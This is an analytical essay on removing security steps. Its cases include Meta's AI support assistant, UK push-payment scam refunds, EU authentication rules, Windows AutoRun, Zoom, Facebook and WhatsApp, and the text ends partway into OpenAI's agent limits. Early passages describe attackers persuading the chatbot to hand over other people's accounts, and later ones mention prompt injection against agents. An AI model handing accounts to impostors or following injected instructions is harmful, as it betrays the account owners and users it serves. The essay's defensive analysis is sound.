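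Critics think the mistake was giving the assistant the power at all. Willison (2026) wrote that Meta had connected its support system to a chatbot able to "fast-forward through the entire account recovery process", and that no support bot should be able to give away an account in one step. The CyberSec Guru called the case a "confused deputy", the security term for a helper that has more privileges than the person it is helping and can be led to use them for that person. Schneier (2026) goes further in *Hacking Meta’s AI Chatbot*, arguing that blocking this tactic leaves many others and that chatbots built on language models are "not trustworthy enough for this application".

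Meta's explanation and Willison's criticism are compatible. A bug in one check was enough to lose an account because no other check protected the password from changes requested in the chat. A commenter on Schneier's post suggested that the code that sends reset messages should accept only addresses the owner had set up earlier, and that the assistant should never handle the reset codes. With both protections, an attacker would not receive the link, whatever they persuaded the assistant to do. The same reasoning favours a sandbox over a reviewer, and it answers Schneier's objection in the case of password resets.

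The protections don't help people who have lost access to the old mailbox as well as the password, for whom recovery used to be slowest. When they give a new address, a person or a system has to decide whether to believe them. Schneier's doubt is serious in this case, because no fixed comparison can settle the question and the decision depends on evidence an attacker will try to fake.

Human support staff aren't necessarily safer than an AI assistant. The Next Web contrasts the assistant with human agents who would have verified the caller, but The CyberSec Guru describes the old process as an automated queue. Attackers also trick human support staff into giving up accounts, Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the network company Lumen, told Krebs on Security. Human agents did limit the speed of attacks, because a fooled agent gives away one account at a time, while everyone who has seen the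 video can exploit a hole in an automated system.

Meta could restore some of that delay with little inconvenience to honest users. Suppose that when someone asked to change an account's email address, Meta alerted the old address and every logged-in device, then waited two days before making the change. An honest user who once waited three weeks would still recover the account 19 days sooner, and an owner would have two days to notice the alerts and stop a thief. The delay would offer less protection to dormant accounts, whose owners may not check for months, and those are often the accounts with short, valuable names.

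### What honest users gained, and whether the tool is back

The missing check helped only those locked-out users who had lost their old mailbox. Most users still had theirs and would never have noticed the check, since comparing the address they gave with the one on file would have taken a fraction of a second. The incident is therefore poor evidence that quick recovery has to be insecure, because the fix would have kept nearly all of the speed.

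It's unclear whether the tool did more good than harm before May 31, because Meta hasn't published how many honest users it let back in. If each stolen account meant ten hours of trouble, the figure Herley used for phishing victims, the owners of the 20,225 accounts would have lost about 200,000 hours. To match that, the tool would have had to save 200,000 honest people an hour each, which is conceivable for a service of Instagram's size. But ten hours may be far too low for someone who had a stranger read their private messages or who ran a business through the account. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* reports that people whose accounts were stolen said they had no way to reach a human.

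As with the pandemic loans, much of the loss fell on others. The owners lost their accounts, while Meta saved on support and, according to the Maine listing, did not offer them identity theft protection. Meta suffered bad publicity and had to report to state authorities, so it had more reason to worry about failure than a lender with a government guarantee. Even so, it evidently did not test the address check thoroughly before launch.

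In its June notice, Meta promised to repair the check before relaunching the tool and to review similar recovery processes on its other platforms. It is unclear whether the tool has returned. Meta's *Customer support* page, still online in September 2026, advertises an assistant that resets passwords and helps people regain access, "now on Facebook and coming soon to Instagram". It also repeats the offer of login help for selected cases in the US and Canada. The page doesn't mention the incident or explain what proof the assistant will accept from someone who can no longer open the old mailbox.

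## Payment checks, instant transfers and who pays for fraud

Pandemic lenders and Meta both removed checks while other people bore most of the losses. Banks in the United Kingdom were in a similar position with one common type of payment fraud until October 2024, when they had to start refunding most victims. The change offers evidence of what companies do about friction once they have to pay for the losses.

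Fast transfers make this kind of fraud hard to undo. A victim who has second thoughts that evening may still be able to stop a transfer that takes a day to arrive, but if the transfer arrives in seconds and is final, the scammer can move the money before the victim becomes suspicious, often through *mule accounts*, which receive stolen money on a criminal's behalf. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), a study of such fraud commissioned by the UK's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), found that victims' banks recovered some or all of the money in only 28 percent of refundable claims, and recovered only 16 percent of the total value.

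### Payments by thieves and payments by victims

A thief who steals a customer's card details or password can impersonate the customer to make an *unauthorised* payment, though two-factor authentication will often stop this. In an *authorised push payment* (APP) scam, someone persuades the customer to send the money by deceiving them about who will receive it or what it is for. Identity checks don't help, because the customer has the right phone and enters the right code.

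In the European Economic Area (the EU plus three neighbours), scammers persuaded customers to make 74 percent of fraudulent bank transfers by value in 2024, up from 65 percent a year earlier, according to the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025) by the European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Central Bank (ECB). With cards, by contrast, thieves placed the order themselves in about 90 percent of fraud by value. Customers bore 38 percent of the losses from card fraud and about 85 percent of those from transfer fraud. The EBA (2025) attributes the customers' share of transfer losses mainly to scams that tricked people into paying.

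The European data don't show that more money is lost to fraud through instant transfers than through slower ones. Between early 2022 and late 2024, the number of instant transfers in much of the EU grew by 98 percent and the number of fraudulent ones by 175 percent, so the chance that a transfer was fraudulent rose by about 39 percent. But the value of the fraud grew more slowly than the value of the payments. In late 2024 the average fraudulent instant transfer was €1,332, compared with €3,012 for a fraudulent traditional one, partly because companies still tend to use traditional transfers for large sums. Speed makes stolen money harder to recover, but the effect of speed can't be separated in these figures from differences in who uses each system.

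### How the UK came to require refunds

Most UK transfers between bank accounts go through Faster Payments, which delivers money almost immediately. By 2023 consumers were losing £460 million a year to authorised push payment (APP) scams.

One defence was Confirmation of Payee, which compares the name the customer typed with the name on the receiving account. The largest banking groups introduced it from 2020, covering about 90 percent of transactions. It takes an honest customer a few seconds. If a fake electricity bill directs the payment to an account in a stranger's name, the customer gets a warning. The check is less useful against a seller who takes payment in their own name for goods that don't exist. A scammer can also tell the victim to expect a mismatch.

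Many banks had also joined a voluntary code on refunds. In 2023 its members returned 68 percent of the money their customers lost to APP scams. Non-members returned 17 percent, excluding TSB, which had its own refund guarantee. Average losses were also almost four times higher on transactions outside the code. Paying refunds may have made banks more careful, or the more careful banks may have been the ones that joined. The bank that held the scammer's account generally paid nothing.

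Since October 2024, refunds have been compulsory under these rules:

- The victim's bank normally refunds the money within five business days, and the bank that received it covers half.
- The duty stops at £85,000 per claim. The regulator had first proposed £415,000.
- The bank may hold back up to £100, and may refuse a customer who wasn't cautious enough. Neither exception applies if a vulnerability made it materially harder for the customer to resist the scam.
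- The duty doesn't cover payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, most payments between a customer's own accounts, or ordinary disputes about goods and services.

If someone loses £5,000 to a person posing as their builder, each bank therefore pays £2,500, or slightly less if the victim's bank holds back the £100. Someone who loses £100,000 has no right to a refund of the last £15,000. In a sample covering most of the market, only 108 claims exceeded the cap in the first year, or 0.07 percent of refundable claims.

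Banks told Frontier Economics that they had responded by adding warnings, questions, holds and account freezes. One firm outside the voluntary code said the prospect of paying refunds had led its chief executive to order a review of its defences. The firm then built new detection models, began holding risky payments, and made its name-check messages clearer. It reported losses of about half what it had forecast.

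Some of the new measures barely inconvenience honest customers. One bank added an indicator to its app that shows customers whether they are really on the phone with the bank. The bank says the indicator and new detection rules together cut reports of scammers posing as the bank by more than 70 percent. This friction is selective because genuine calls carry on as before. Victims who already believe the scammer are much harder to dissuade. Banks reported that experienced staff sometimes had to make several calls, some lasting hours, and that a few customers still insisted on paying.

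### Did losses fall?

Frontier Economics compared April to December 2023, before banks knew the final rules, with the first year of compulsory refunds.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Lost to APP scams per £1 million sent | £181 | £116 |
| Scam payments per month | 39,600 | 34,700 |
| Share of lost money that banks refunded | 54% | 65% |
| Yearly losses on payments abroad (2023 and 2025) | £21 million | £60 million |
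| Yearly losses on payments to crypto exchanges (2023 and 2025) | £59 million | £153 million |

After adjusting for the time of year, Frontier Economics estimates that losses fell by 21 percent, or £73 million a year. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, shows more claims in 2025, but it counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, while Frontier Economics counts it when the victim pays. Victims of investment scams may take 18 months to report them, which means many claims from 2025 concern payments made before the rule. This delay also makes the 21 percent estimate a poor guide to investment scams, which made up 29 percent of losses in April 2023.

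The difference in dates may not explain everything. Frontier Economics notes in its technical report that, even excluding investment scams, claims were worth about 20 percent more in the second half of 2025 than in the second half of 2023. Some of these claims may have been for old scams that victims reported late. But the number of scam payments had also risen, reaching 44,600 in June 2025, above the 2023 peak. Most of the increase came from small purchases and fake job offers. Some banks said that scammers had begun asking victims for several small payments to avoid setting off alarms, much as a hijacked agent might split a large payment. The fall in losses may therefore be partly temporary.

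It's also hard to show how much of the fall the rule caused, because it applied to every bank at once and left no comparison group. Frontier Economics relies partly on differences between firms. The five that had received the most scam money relative to their size cut that rate by 52 to 94 percent, while the five that had received the least cut it by at most 23 percent. That fits the theory that firms respond when they have more to lose. But unusually high rates tend to fall back towards the average, and firms with poor controls had the most room to improve. The interviews are more persuasive, since several firms that had rarely paid refunds said they invested because of the new liability. Banks that already paid refunds mostly said the rule sped up existing plans.

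Reported reimbursement rates vary because they count different losses. The PSR (2026) says firms returned 88 percent of the money lost in claims they accepted as refundable, or £316 million, in the 18 months to March 2026. Plenitude Consulting's *PSR Publishes Latest APP Scams Reimbursement Dashboard* (2026) gives the same percentage for the first 12 months. Frontier Economics' 65 percent also includes many losses the reimbursement rules don't cover, such as payments to crypto exchanges. Rates at individual firms ranged from 21 to 94 percent, though differences in record-keeping explain some of the spread. Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026) says the regulator planned a formal consultation on these inconsistencies for December 2026.

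Critics quoted by Payment Expert (2026) call the scheme an "expensive refund mechanism" that doesn't stop scams at their source. Refunds alone just move losses from customers to banks, so the scheme produces a net gain only if it prevents fraud. Frontier Economics subtracts £44 million to £56 million in extra costs for detection, claims handling and reporting from the £73 million fall in losses, leaving a gain of £17 million to £29 million a year.

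That estimate leaves out losses from scams that victims are slow to report, which may have fallen by another £18 million, and a possible shift by scammers to payments abroad, where losses rose by £39 million. If the rule caused all of that rise, the result lies between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. Frontier Economics still thinks the scheme is worthwhile, because fraud would probably have grown without it. That is plausible, but nobody has measured how much fraud would have grown.

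### Zelle and the tiny share

In the United States, New York attorney general Letitia James sued the operator of the payment network Zelle in August 2025, seeking to hold it responsible for similar losses. Zelle lets people send money quickly between bank accounts, and seven large banks own its operator, Early Warning Services. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency, had dropped a similar case earlier that year, after the Trump administration fired its leader and halted most of its work, as Fortune (2025) reported.

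The suit accuses the operator of rushing Zelle out in 2017 to compete with Venmo and PayPal, and of putting speed and ease of use ahead of security, according to JURIST's *New York AG brings corporate fraud charges against payment platform Zelle*. James says the missing safety features let fraudsters steal more than $1 billion.

Zelle replies that scams start with criminals manipulating people "long before dollars move", and that guaranteed payouts would invite more scams. It also says that fraud and scams make up only 0.02 percent of its transactions. In Payment Expert's *Zelle's 1bn fraud lawsuit proceeds* (2026), Zelle compares the risk with everyday ones such as food poisoning.

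On July 20, 2026, a state judge let nearly all of the case proceed to the exchange of evidence, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *New York court refuses to dismiss attorney general's sweeping fraud case* (2026). The judge decided only that the allegations, if true, could support the claims. Zelle plans to appeal, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Says Zelle Must Face New York AG's Suit Over 'Rampant' Fraud* (2026).

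The $1 billion and the 0.02 percent can both be right. If a network carries $1 trillion a year and loses 0.02 percent of it to fraud, it loses $200 million a year, or $1 billion in five years. Across the EEA, fraud was a smaller share of payments in 2024, about 0.002 percent by value, and still came to €4.2 billion. The operator can also count only the fraud it knows about, and in a UK survey, about half of APP scam victims hadn't tried to get their money back.

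When fraud takes a tiny share of the money sent, checking every payment can cost more than it saves, but checking the riskiest payments can still be worthwhile. If the average payment is $500 and fraud takes 0.02 percent of the value, the expected loss is 10 cents per payment. If interrupting a payment costs 20 cents, interrupting all of them would cost more than all the fraud. Now suppose software can pick out the 1 percent of payments that contain half the fraud. At the same average size, each of those carries an expected loss of $5, so a warning that stops one in five of the frauds saves $1 per payment, five times what it costs. The 0.02 percent figure therefore doesn't show whether Zelle had enough checks on its riskiest payments.

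British scam losses fell in the first year of compulsory refunds, though fraud outside the scheme rose. The fall casts some doubt on Zelle's prediction that guaranteed payouts would bring more scams.

### A European exemption that firms have to earn

European law takes another approach to card payments, letting firms remove a check only while their fraud stays low. It normally requires *strong customer authentication*, a form of two-factor authentication. A payment firm may skip this for a remote payment, such as an online purchase, if its own fraud rate is low enough. The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2017) sets these limits:

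| Largest payment that can skip the check | Highest fraud rate allowed, remote card payments | Highest fraud rate allowed, remote transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

If the fraud rate were the same for payments of every size, a firm exactly at the card limits would lose an average of 13 cents on a €100 payment, 15 cents on a €250 payment and 5 cents on a €500 payment. The limits tighten fast enough that the expected loss doesn't grow much as payments get larger.

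Under *Exemptions from Strong Customer Authentication*, a chapter of the same regulation, a firm must not only have a low fraud rate but also analyse each payment as it happens and find no specified warning signs. The fraud rate covers all of the firm's remote card payments, whatever their size and whether or not the customer passed the check. According to the EBA's *Calculation of fraud rates in relation to Exemption Threshold Values (ETVs)*, a firm with a rate of 0.10 percent may therefore skip the check only for payments up to €100, even if its larger payments are unusually safe. A firm whose fraud rate stays over the limit for a payment range for two consecutive quarters must immediately stop using the exemption for that range.

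In 2024 fraud took 0.091 percent of the value of remote payments on cards issued in the EEA. A firm with that rate could use the exemption up to €100. It would have to cut fraud by about a third to reach €250, and by almost nine-tenths to reach €500. (The average includes purchases from sellers around the world, so it is only a rough guide to what a particular firm would calculate.)

This gives a firm that wants a faster checkout a reason to reduce fraud first, perhaps with better detection that customers never notice. If it skips too many checks and fraud rises, it loses the exemption and its customers have to complete the extra step again, a limit the pandemic lenders didn't face. Regulators don't have to decide how much friction each shop should have.

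However, a firm can meet the limit on its average fraud rate even if one group of its payments has a much higher rate. Suppose it handles €99 million of payments with a fraud rate of 0.05 percent and €1 million with a rate of 5 percent. Its overall rate is just under 0.10 percent, so it qualifies for the €100 exemption. The analysis of each payment is supposed to catch the high-fraud group.

Some evidence suggests that the underlying check works. Card fraud rates were about 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the EEA, where the law may not require strong authentication, than on domestic payments. Part of that gap is probably because thieves look for sellers with weak checks and foreign purchases differ in other ways. Among bank transfers, authenticated payments had more fraud, probably because firms apply the check to the riskier ones. Neither comparison measures how much fraud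 the check prevents, and the check offers little protection against fraud that relies on persuading the customer.

### Should whoever chooses the friction bear the loss?

The economic argument for the UK rule runs as follows:

1. Payment firms decide which checks a payment has to pass.
2. Like the pandemic lenders, a firm that doesn't bear the loss has little reason to add a check, even when the check would prevent more loss than it costs.
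3. A firm can often prevent fraud more cheaply than a customer can, because it sees patterns across many accounts.
4. Making the firm bear the loss therefore brings the amount of friction closer to what is best for the firm and its customers together.

Suppose a check costs £1 per risky payment and prevents an average of £3 in losses. A bank that pays the full refund saves £3, and one that pays half saves £1.50, so both should add the check. If the check costs £2, it still prevents more in losses than it costs, but two banks that split the refund would each save only £1.50, so neither would pay for it alone. The UK's equal split gave receiving banks a reason to look for mule accounts, but it gave any sending bank that had been refunding its customers in full less incentive to check payments.

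The first premise is only partly true, because other companies also decide how much friction their users face. A social network, for example, decides how easily a stranger can place a fake advertisement. In the UK, 69 percent of cases of this fraud and 30 percent of the money lost start on online platforms, while calls and texts account for another 12 percent of cases and 31 percent of the money. By the argument's own logic, those companies should bear some of the loss, as should the maker of an AI agent that buys things for a customer. Zelle's point that scams start elsewhere supports dividing the losses among more companies, but it doesn't show that the payment network should pay nothing.

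Customers may also take less care if they expect a refund. One firm complained to Frontier Economics that people buying expensive trainers from a stranger on Facebook Marketplace no longer had any reason to check the seller. Firms refused only 3 percent of claims for lack of care, but this is weak evidence that customers are careful, because firms find the standard hard to apply and nobody recorded such refusals before the rule. Better evidence is that only 24 percent of consumers knew the rule existed in January 2025, since a rule can't easily make people careless if they haven't heard of it.

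It is still unclear whether refunding fraud victims makes buyers less careful with small purchases. Firms expected carelessness to appear there first, and payments in purchase scams have risen by more than 10 percent, but scammers switching to smaller sums could also explain the rise. Banks may withhold £100 from a refund, which gives buyers some reason to stay careful, and 14 of the 21 firms with data do so. Suspected false claims have also increased, from about 1,500 to 2,600 a quarter, though the whole increase came from one group of firms.

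Liability may also lead banks to turn away honest people. A bank that pays when its customer receives stolen money has a reason to freeze or close any account that looks suspicious. Firms reported doing both and checking new customers more strictly. One consumer group worried about how freezes and delays affect people such as a scam victim who could barely leave home and relied on online banking.

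Frontier Economics judges the risk of people losing access to banking to be limited, but firms supplied no comparable figures on how many honest payments they held or how often they were wrong. Those figures matter because scams are rare, at about 90 in every million Faster Payments after the rule began. In every million payments, a check that wrongly stopped 0.1 percent of honest ones would hold up about 1,000 of them and catch at most 90 scams. One source told Frontier Economics that when a firm made customers use a card reader the first time they paid a shop directly from their bank account, the share who completed the payment fell by about 10 percentage points.

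Banks can pass their costs on to all customers, including those who would never fall for a scam, but so far the amount is small. The total paid in refunds hasn't changed, because the fall in fraud offset the higher refund rate. If banks passed on £56 million, the top of the range for their other costs, it would come to about £1 a year per UK adult. Some firms face a much heavier burden. At one, yearly refund costs rose by the equivalent of 2.6 percent of revenue, and small or growing firms may find such costs harder to absorb. The PSR says there is no evidence that any firm has left the market because of the rule, but the evaluation covers only the rule's first year.

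## Software and social platforms that removed a step

When a software company leaves out a security check, the harm often falls on its users or on people who have never used the product, so the losses don't show up in the company's own accounts as they do for a bank that refunds fraud victims. In each of the four cases below, a company removed a step for users, outsiders exploited the gap or could have, and someone eventually put a step back.

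### Windows AutoRun

Windows used to look for a file called autorun.inf whenever someone inserted a disc or memory stick, and could start the program listed in it. Many software companies relied on this to launch their installers, according to Microsoft's *AutoRun changes in Windows 7* (2009). Customers installing a program from a CD didn't have to find the right file to click.

Malware could write its own autorun.inf to any memory stick in an infected computer, and the stick then carried the infection to the next computer. Dark Reading reported that the Conficker worm added a menu entry such as "open folder to view files", which installed the worm when the user clicked it. Malware that abused AutoRun rose from 2.17 percent of the security company ESET's detections in June 2007 to 10.3 percent nine months later, the largest share of any type, according to Internet News' *Do You Know Where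 That USB Drive Has Been?*. Careful users had trouble protecting themselves because two of the settings for switching AutoRun off did not fully work, according to *Microsoft Windows Does Not Disable AutoRun Properly*, a warning from US-CERT, the US government's computer emergency team.

In April 2009 Microsoft announced that Windows 7 would ignore AutoRun on memory sticks. It kept the feature for CDs and DVDs, which malware can't easily write to. *Changes in Windows to meet changes in threat landscape* (Microsoft, 2009) describes the change as a shift in the balance between security and usability. Owners of Windows XP and Vista could download the same change from November 2009, but Microsoft didn't send it out through Windows Update until February 2011. *Deeper insight into the Security Advisory 967940 update* (Shostack, 2011) explains that hardware and software partners had concerns and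 that the feature had real uses. Microsoft didn't class the change as a security update, because AutoRun was working as designed.

Microsoft's *Autorun-Related Malware Declines and the June 2011 Security Bulletin Release* (2011) reports that by May 2011 the company's removal tool was finding 59 percent fewer infections per scanned computer on XP than in 2010, and 74 percent fewer on Vista. *Microsoft Security Intelligence Report* (Faulhaber, Lambert and colleagues, 2011) gives a fall of 62 to 82 percent, depending on the version of Windows, between January and May for the malware families that abused AutoRun.

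Microsoft had no comparison group of similar, unchanged computers, so other causes may have contributed to the drop. Shostack also concedes that Microsoft couldn't tell how many infections AutoRun had caused, since most of this malware had several ways to spread. But the drop was large and quick, and closing this route would have made little difference if the others had worked just as well. The change didn't eliminate Conficker, which Microsoft still detected on 1.7 million systems in the last quarter of 2011. By then the worm was getting into organisations mainly through weak or stolen passwords.

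Microsoft's long wait to make the update automatic probably allowed many infections. According to The Register (2011), XP and Vista had 1.3 million fewer infections in the three months after the automatic update than in the three months before. If an automatic update would have prevented as many in each of the five quarters when the fix was only an optional download, the delay allowed about 6.5 million infections. This estimate is crude because the amount of malware was changing. Still, the people most likely to pick up an infected memory stick were probably unlikely to look for an optional fix on Microsoft's website.

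### Zoom's hidden web server

After a security update, Apple's Safari browser began asking Mac users who clicked a Zoom link whether they wanted to open Zoom. According to the law firm ZwillGen, Zoom saw the question as an inconvenience and found a way around it. In July 2018, an update to Zoom's Mac app quietly installed a web server, a background program that could receive the browser's request and open Zoom directly. This saved users one click per meeting. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) counted 3.8 million users whose Macs received the web server.

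Once links could open Zoom without a confirmation prompt, a web page unrelated to any meeting the user wanted to join could open it too. The FTC alleged that this increased the risk of strangers watching people through their cameras, and that Zoom had added no measures to offset that risk. The web server also remained on the computer after a user deleted Zoom, and in some circumstances could reinstall the app.

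Safari's question about opening Zoom was better than most confirmation prompts because users don't have to understand a command or inspect an address to answer it. They can approve it without thinking when they're about to join a meeting, and they have an obvious reason to refuse if it suddenly appears while they're reading an unrelated page. The chance of catching an attack (d in the earlier rule) should therefore be fairly high, and the burden of the interruption very low.

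In July 2019, after a security researcher made the problem public, Apple restored the question by using an automatic update to remove Zoom's web server from users' Macs. The privacy group EPIC complained to the FTC that month, according to its *In re Zoom*. ZwillGen points out that the FTC alleged no tangible harm to consumers, so there was little effect to measure. The case is evidence that Zoom took a risk on its users' behalf to save them a click, but it doesn't show that anyone was spied on.

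Zoom made meetings easy to join, which caused visible trouble in 2020, when the pandemic moved classes and meetings online. Strangers used links and meeting numbers that had become public to join meetings and disrupt them. In April 2020 Zoom turned on passcodes and waiting rooms by default for many accounts. A passcode built into the invitation link adds no step for invited guests and stops someone who guesses a meeting number, but not someone who has the link. A waiting room can keep that person out if the host checks who is in it.

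### Facebook and the data of users' friends

Facebook removed the step of asking friends before sharing their data with outside apps. From 2010 at the latest, a person who installed an outside company's app also gave that company access to their friends' data, unless the friends had found and changed a separate setting. Few did, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019). The data could include birthdays, photos, work histories and "likes". This access made apps easier to build and more useful from the start. A birthday calendar, for instance, would work even if none of the user's friends had heard of it.

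In 2014 the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica paid for a personality survey that ran through a Facebook app. Phillips, in *Opinion of the Commission*, writing for the FTC, found that the app collected data from 250,000 to 270,000 people who took part and from 50 to 65 million of their friends. Half of the participants at first refused to let the app have their Facebook data. Cambridge Analytica and its partners then added an assurance that the app would not download names or anything else identifiable, which was false. (Cambridge Analytica was bankrupt and never answered the charges, so the FTC accepted the facts as alleged.)

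Those refusals suggest that the permission request protected some people until the app included a lie. But nobody asked the participants' friends, who outnumbered them by about 200 to one. The app and the analysis cost Cambridge Analytica and its affiliate a little over $500,000, which is about $2 per participant, or a cent per person when friends are counted. Recruiting 50 million people at $2 each would have cost about $100 million. Asking each friend would therefore have been strongly selective friction. It would have slowed honest developers too, but an app that people like can win over their friends one at a time, while a company that has to pay each participant can't afford to recruit that many.

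Facebook knew about the problem before the survey began, and by August 2013 it had decided to end the access. It wrote in an internal document that users "should not be able to act as a proxy" for friends who had shown no interest in an app. An audit the next month found one app that had made more than 450 million requests for data, about 33 times its number of monthly users. Facebook announced the change in April 2014. New apps lost the access at once, but existing ones kept it until April 2015.

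Cambridge Analytica's project depended on that extra year. The researcher who supplied its data created his app in November 2013, according to the *Complaint* (2019) filed by the SEC, the US financial markets regulator. That was three months after Facebook's internal decision. Phillips found that the researcher was an appealing partner because his app was exempt as an existing one. The survey ran in the summer of 2014, after Facebook had publicly announced that it was ending such access.

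Facebook delayed the change partly because developers needed time to rebuild apps that used friends' data. The Justice Department alleges that Facebook also had a self-interested reason, and that it considered how much developers spent on advertising or what data they could offer in return when deciding which of them would keep their access. More than two dozen kept access to friends' data after April 2015, a few of them until June 2018. Facebook settled the case and accepted a $5 billion penalty.

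The new rule stopped most apps from collecting friends' data, but its effect on misuse is hard to measure because people don't notice when someone copies their data. The rule also couldn't recover data that apps had already collected. The researcher and Cambridge Analytica's affiliate both certified that they had deleted the data, but the FTC found that others still had it. By contrast, the AutoRun update stopped new infections, and owners could still clean infected machines.

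### WhatsApp's forwarding limits

WhatsApp once let people forward a message to many chats at once, and put a quick forward button beside photos and videos. People used these features to share useful information, jokes and prayers, but also rumours. *WhatsApp curbs India service after lynchings* (Sturdee, 2018) reported that mobs in India killed more than 20 people in two months after viral messages accused the victims of child kidnapping and other crimes.

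In July 2018 WhatsApp began testing a forwarding limit of five chats at a time in India and removed the quick forward button there, according to its *More changes to forwarding*. The Indian news site The Quint noted that someone who wanted to reach 50 chats would now have to forward the message ten times. In January 2019 WhatsApp reduced the limit from 20 chats to five worldwide, according to DW's *WhatsApp restricts message forwarding* (2019). In April 2020 WhatsApp set a stricter limit of one chat at a time for messages that had already been forwarded many times.

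WhatsApp says that the earlier limits cut forwarding by 25 percent worldwide. Within weeks of the 2020 rule, it reported a 70 percent fall in highly forwarded messages (The Next Web, *WhatsApp sees 70% drop in 'viral message' forwards after applying limits*, 2020). Both figures are the company's own and count forwards rather than harm. Because WhatsApp can't read users' encrypted messages, it can't say how many of the missing forwards were false rumours and how many were useful advice, such as how to wash hands.

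A forwarding limit can stop a message that few readers want to pass on, but it only slows one that many do. Suppose each chat has 100 readers, and one reader in 1,000 forwards a message to as many chats as the app allows. Under the old limit of 20 chats, each person who forwards it leads to two more who do, so the message spreads. Under the new limit of five, each leads to an average of only 0.5 more, so it dies out. If the message is alarming enough that one reader in 20 forwards it, each forwarder leads to 100 more under the old limit and 25 under the new one. Even a limit of one chat would lead to five more, so the message would keep spreading until it ran out of new readers.

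Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019) found a similar pattern with real networks in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* They joined thousands of public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia around elections, mapped which groups shared members, and simulated a message spreading through them like a disease. Lower forwarding limits slowed the spread by a factor of ten or more, but highly contagious messages still reached everyone.

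Delaying a message can limit its spread if people lose interest in the meantime. About 80 percent of the images that Melo and colleagues tracked disappeared from the groups within two days. In their simulation with a forwarding limit of five chats, a message took more than two weeks to reach most users in Indonesia, by which time few real images would still have been circulating. In the simulation for India, which used the actual gaps between posts, 60 percent of users had seen the message after 200 minutes. Automated posting in the Indian groups may explain some of that speed, and extra taps are less likely to deter bots than people.

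The simulation covers public groups, where strangers mix, but most WhatsApp conversations are private. It also predates the one-chat rule, the most selective of the limits. That rule doesn't affect someone sending a family photo to two relatives, and it restricts a rumour only once the rumour has begun to spread. Melo and colleagues had suggested a similar measure, temporarily quarantining suspicious messages that many people had seen but few had passed on. WhatsApp's rule relies only on a count of forwards, so nobody has to read the message.

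None of this shows that the limits saved lives. A rumour about kidnappers can get someone killed after reaching a single village, which doesn't require forwarding it to 20 chats.

### How long the gaps stayed open

| Case | When the gap opened, or abuse began | When a step returned | What seems to have prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoRun | Abuse began more than a decade before 2011 and rose sharply from 2007 | 2009 in Windows 7; February 2011 by automatic update on older versions | Microsoft's data on infections |
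| Zoom's web server | July 2018 | July 2019 | Publicity |
| Facebook friends' data | 2010 or earlier | April 2015 for most apps; June 2018 for the last exceptions | Internal findings of misuse, and users' worries about apps |
| WhatsApp forwarding | Unclear; the killings came in the two months before the first limit | July 2018 in India; January 2019 worldwide | Deaths, and a threat of legal action |

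Measuring the harm did not lead to quick action. Microsoft had good infection data but took 22 months from its announcement to release an automatic update for older computers. Facebook took about 20 months from its decision to cut off most apps. By contrast, Zoom's web server was gone within days of the bad publicity, and WhatsApp announced its Indian limit on the day the government threatened legal action.

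Part of the explanation may be that other companies had built products around AutoRun and friends' data, and they objected or needed time to adapt. Hardly anyone's business depended on Zoom's web server. Mob killings and spying through a camera also make more alarming news than an infected memory stick. Four cases are too few to separate these explanations, but the first suggests that a convenience becomes harder to withdraw once other companies depend on it.

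Legal action mostly came late. The FTC acted against Zoom after Apple had removed the web server, and the $5 billion case against Facebook came four years after most apps had lost access. A 2012 FTC order forbade Facebook to mislead users about who could see their data, but didn't stop the sharing. Publicity may have helped end the last exceptions in June 2018. Facebook had known since December 2015 that the researcher had passed on users' data, but didn't publicly acknowledge it until March 2018.

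### Passkeys and contactless cards

A feature can remove a step without helping attackers. A *passkey*, for example, replaces a password with a secret key stored on the user's phone or computer. To log in, the user unlocks the device, for instance with a fingerprint, and the device uses the key to answer a challenge from the website. The website never receives the key, and the user has no password to remember or type.

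Signing in with a passkey takes less work than typing a password, and it also resists phishing. The browser uses a passkey only at the web address it belongs to, so even a convincing fake bank site gets nothing useful. The browser checks the address at every login, which Herley found to be too much work for users to do themselves.

Contactless cards let a shopper pay without entering a PIN, which also helps a thief who has stolen the card. European payment regulation limits the loss by allowing taps of only up to €50 without a PIN. It also requires a PIN after five taps in a row or once earlier taps total more than €150, depending on which limit the card issuer applies. A thief can therefore take at most a few hundred euros per card, while someone buying lunch rarely has to enter the PIN.

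Both designs replace the step they remove with another protection that demands little of the user, whereas the four platforms put little or nothing in its place. Windows ran a program whether it came from a software company or a stranger, and Facebook generally gave developers access once they had ticked a box to accept its rules. Microsoft's eventual solution resembled the contactless card. It kept the convenience for discs, where abuse was unlikely, and removed it for memory sticks.

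Whether the people at risk chose to use the feature also matters. A cardholder chooses to carry the card and can report it stolen, but Facebook shared the data of friends who had not installed the app, and mobs in India killed people who may never have used WhatsApp.

A passkey protects only the login that uses it. An attacker can bypass the passkey if the website still accepts the old password or will reset the account for anyone who asks convincingly, as Instagram's recovery tool did.

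## How AI companies make and explain these choices

Microsoft and Facebook were slow to withdraw conveniences that other companies had come to depend on. An AI company can try to avoid that problem by launching an agent with tight limits and relaxing them over time. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes this approach as "starting conservatively and improving based on what we learn from real-world use".

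Companies' documents show that they follow three other rules, often in combination. A company may keep the convenient setting as the default and offer a strict one to people who want it. It may compare a new feature with what users actually do, rather than with ideal behaviour. Or it may limit the damage an agent can do, then let the agent work with less supervision.

### Launching with limits and lifting them later

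OpenAI's first browsing agent, Operator, refused some high-risk tasks and asked for confirmation before critical actions, according to OpenAI's *Operator System Card*. In July 2025 OpenAI combined Operator's browser with connectors and a terminal for running code, and called the result ChatGPT agent. A prompt injection could do more damage to an agent with so many tools, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) set out three limits meant to guard against it:

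- The agent had no access to ChatGPT's memory, so an attacker couldn't use it to steal what ChatGPT remembered.
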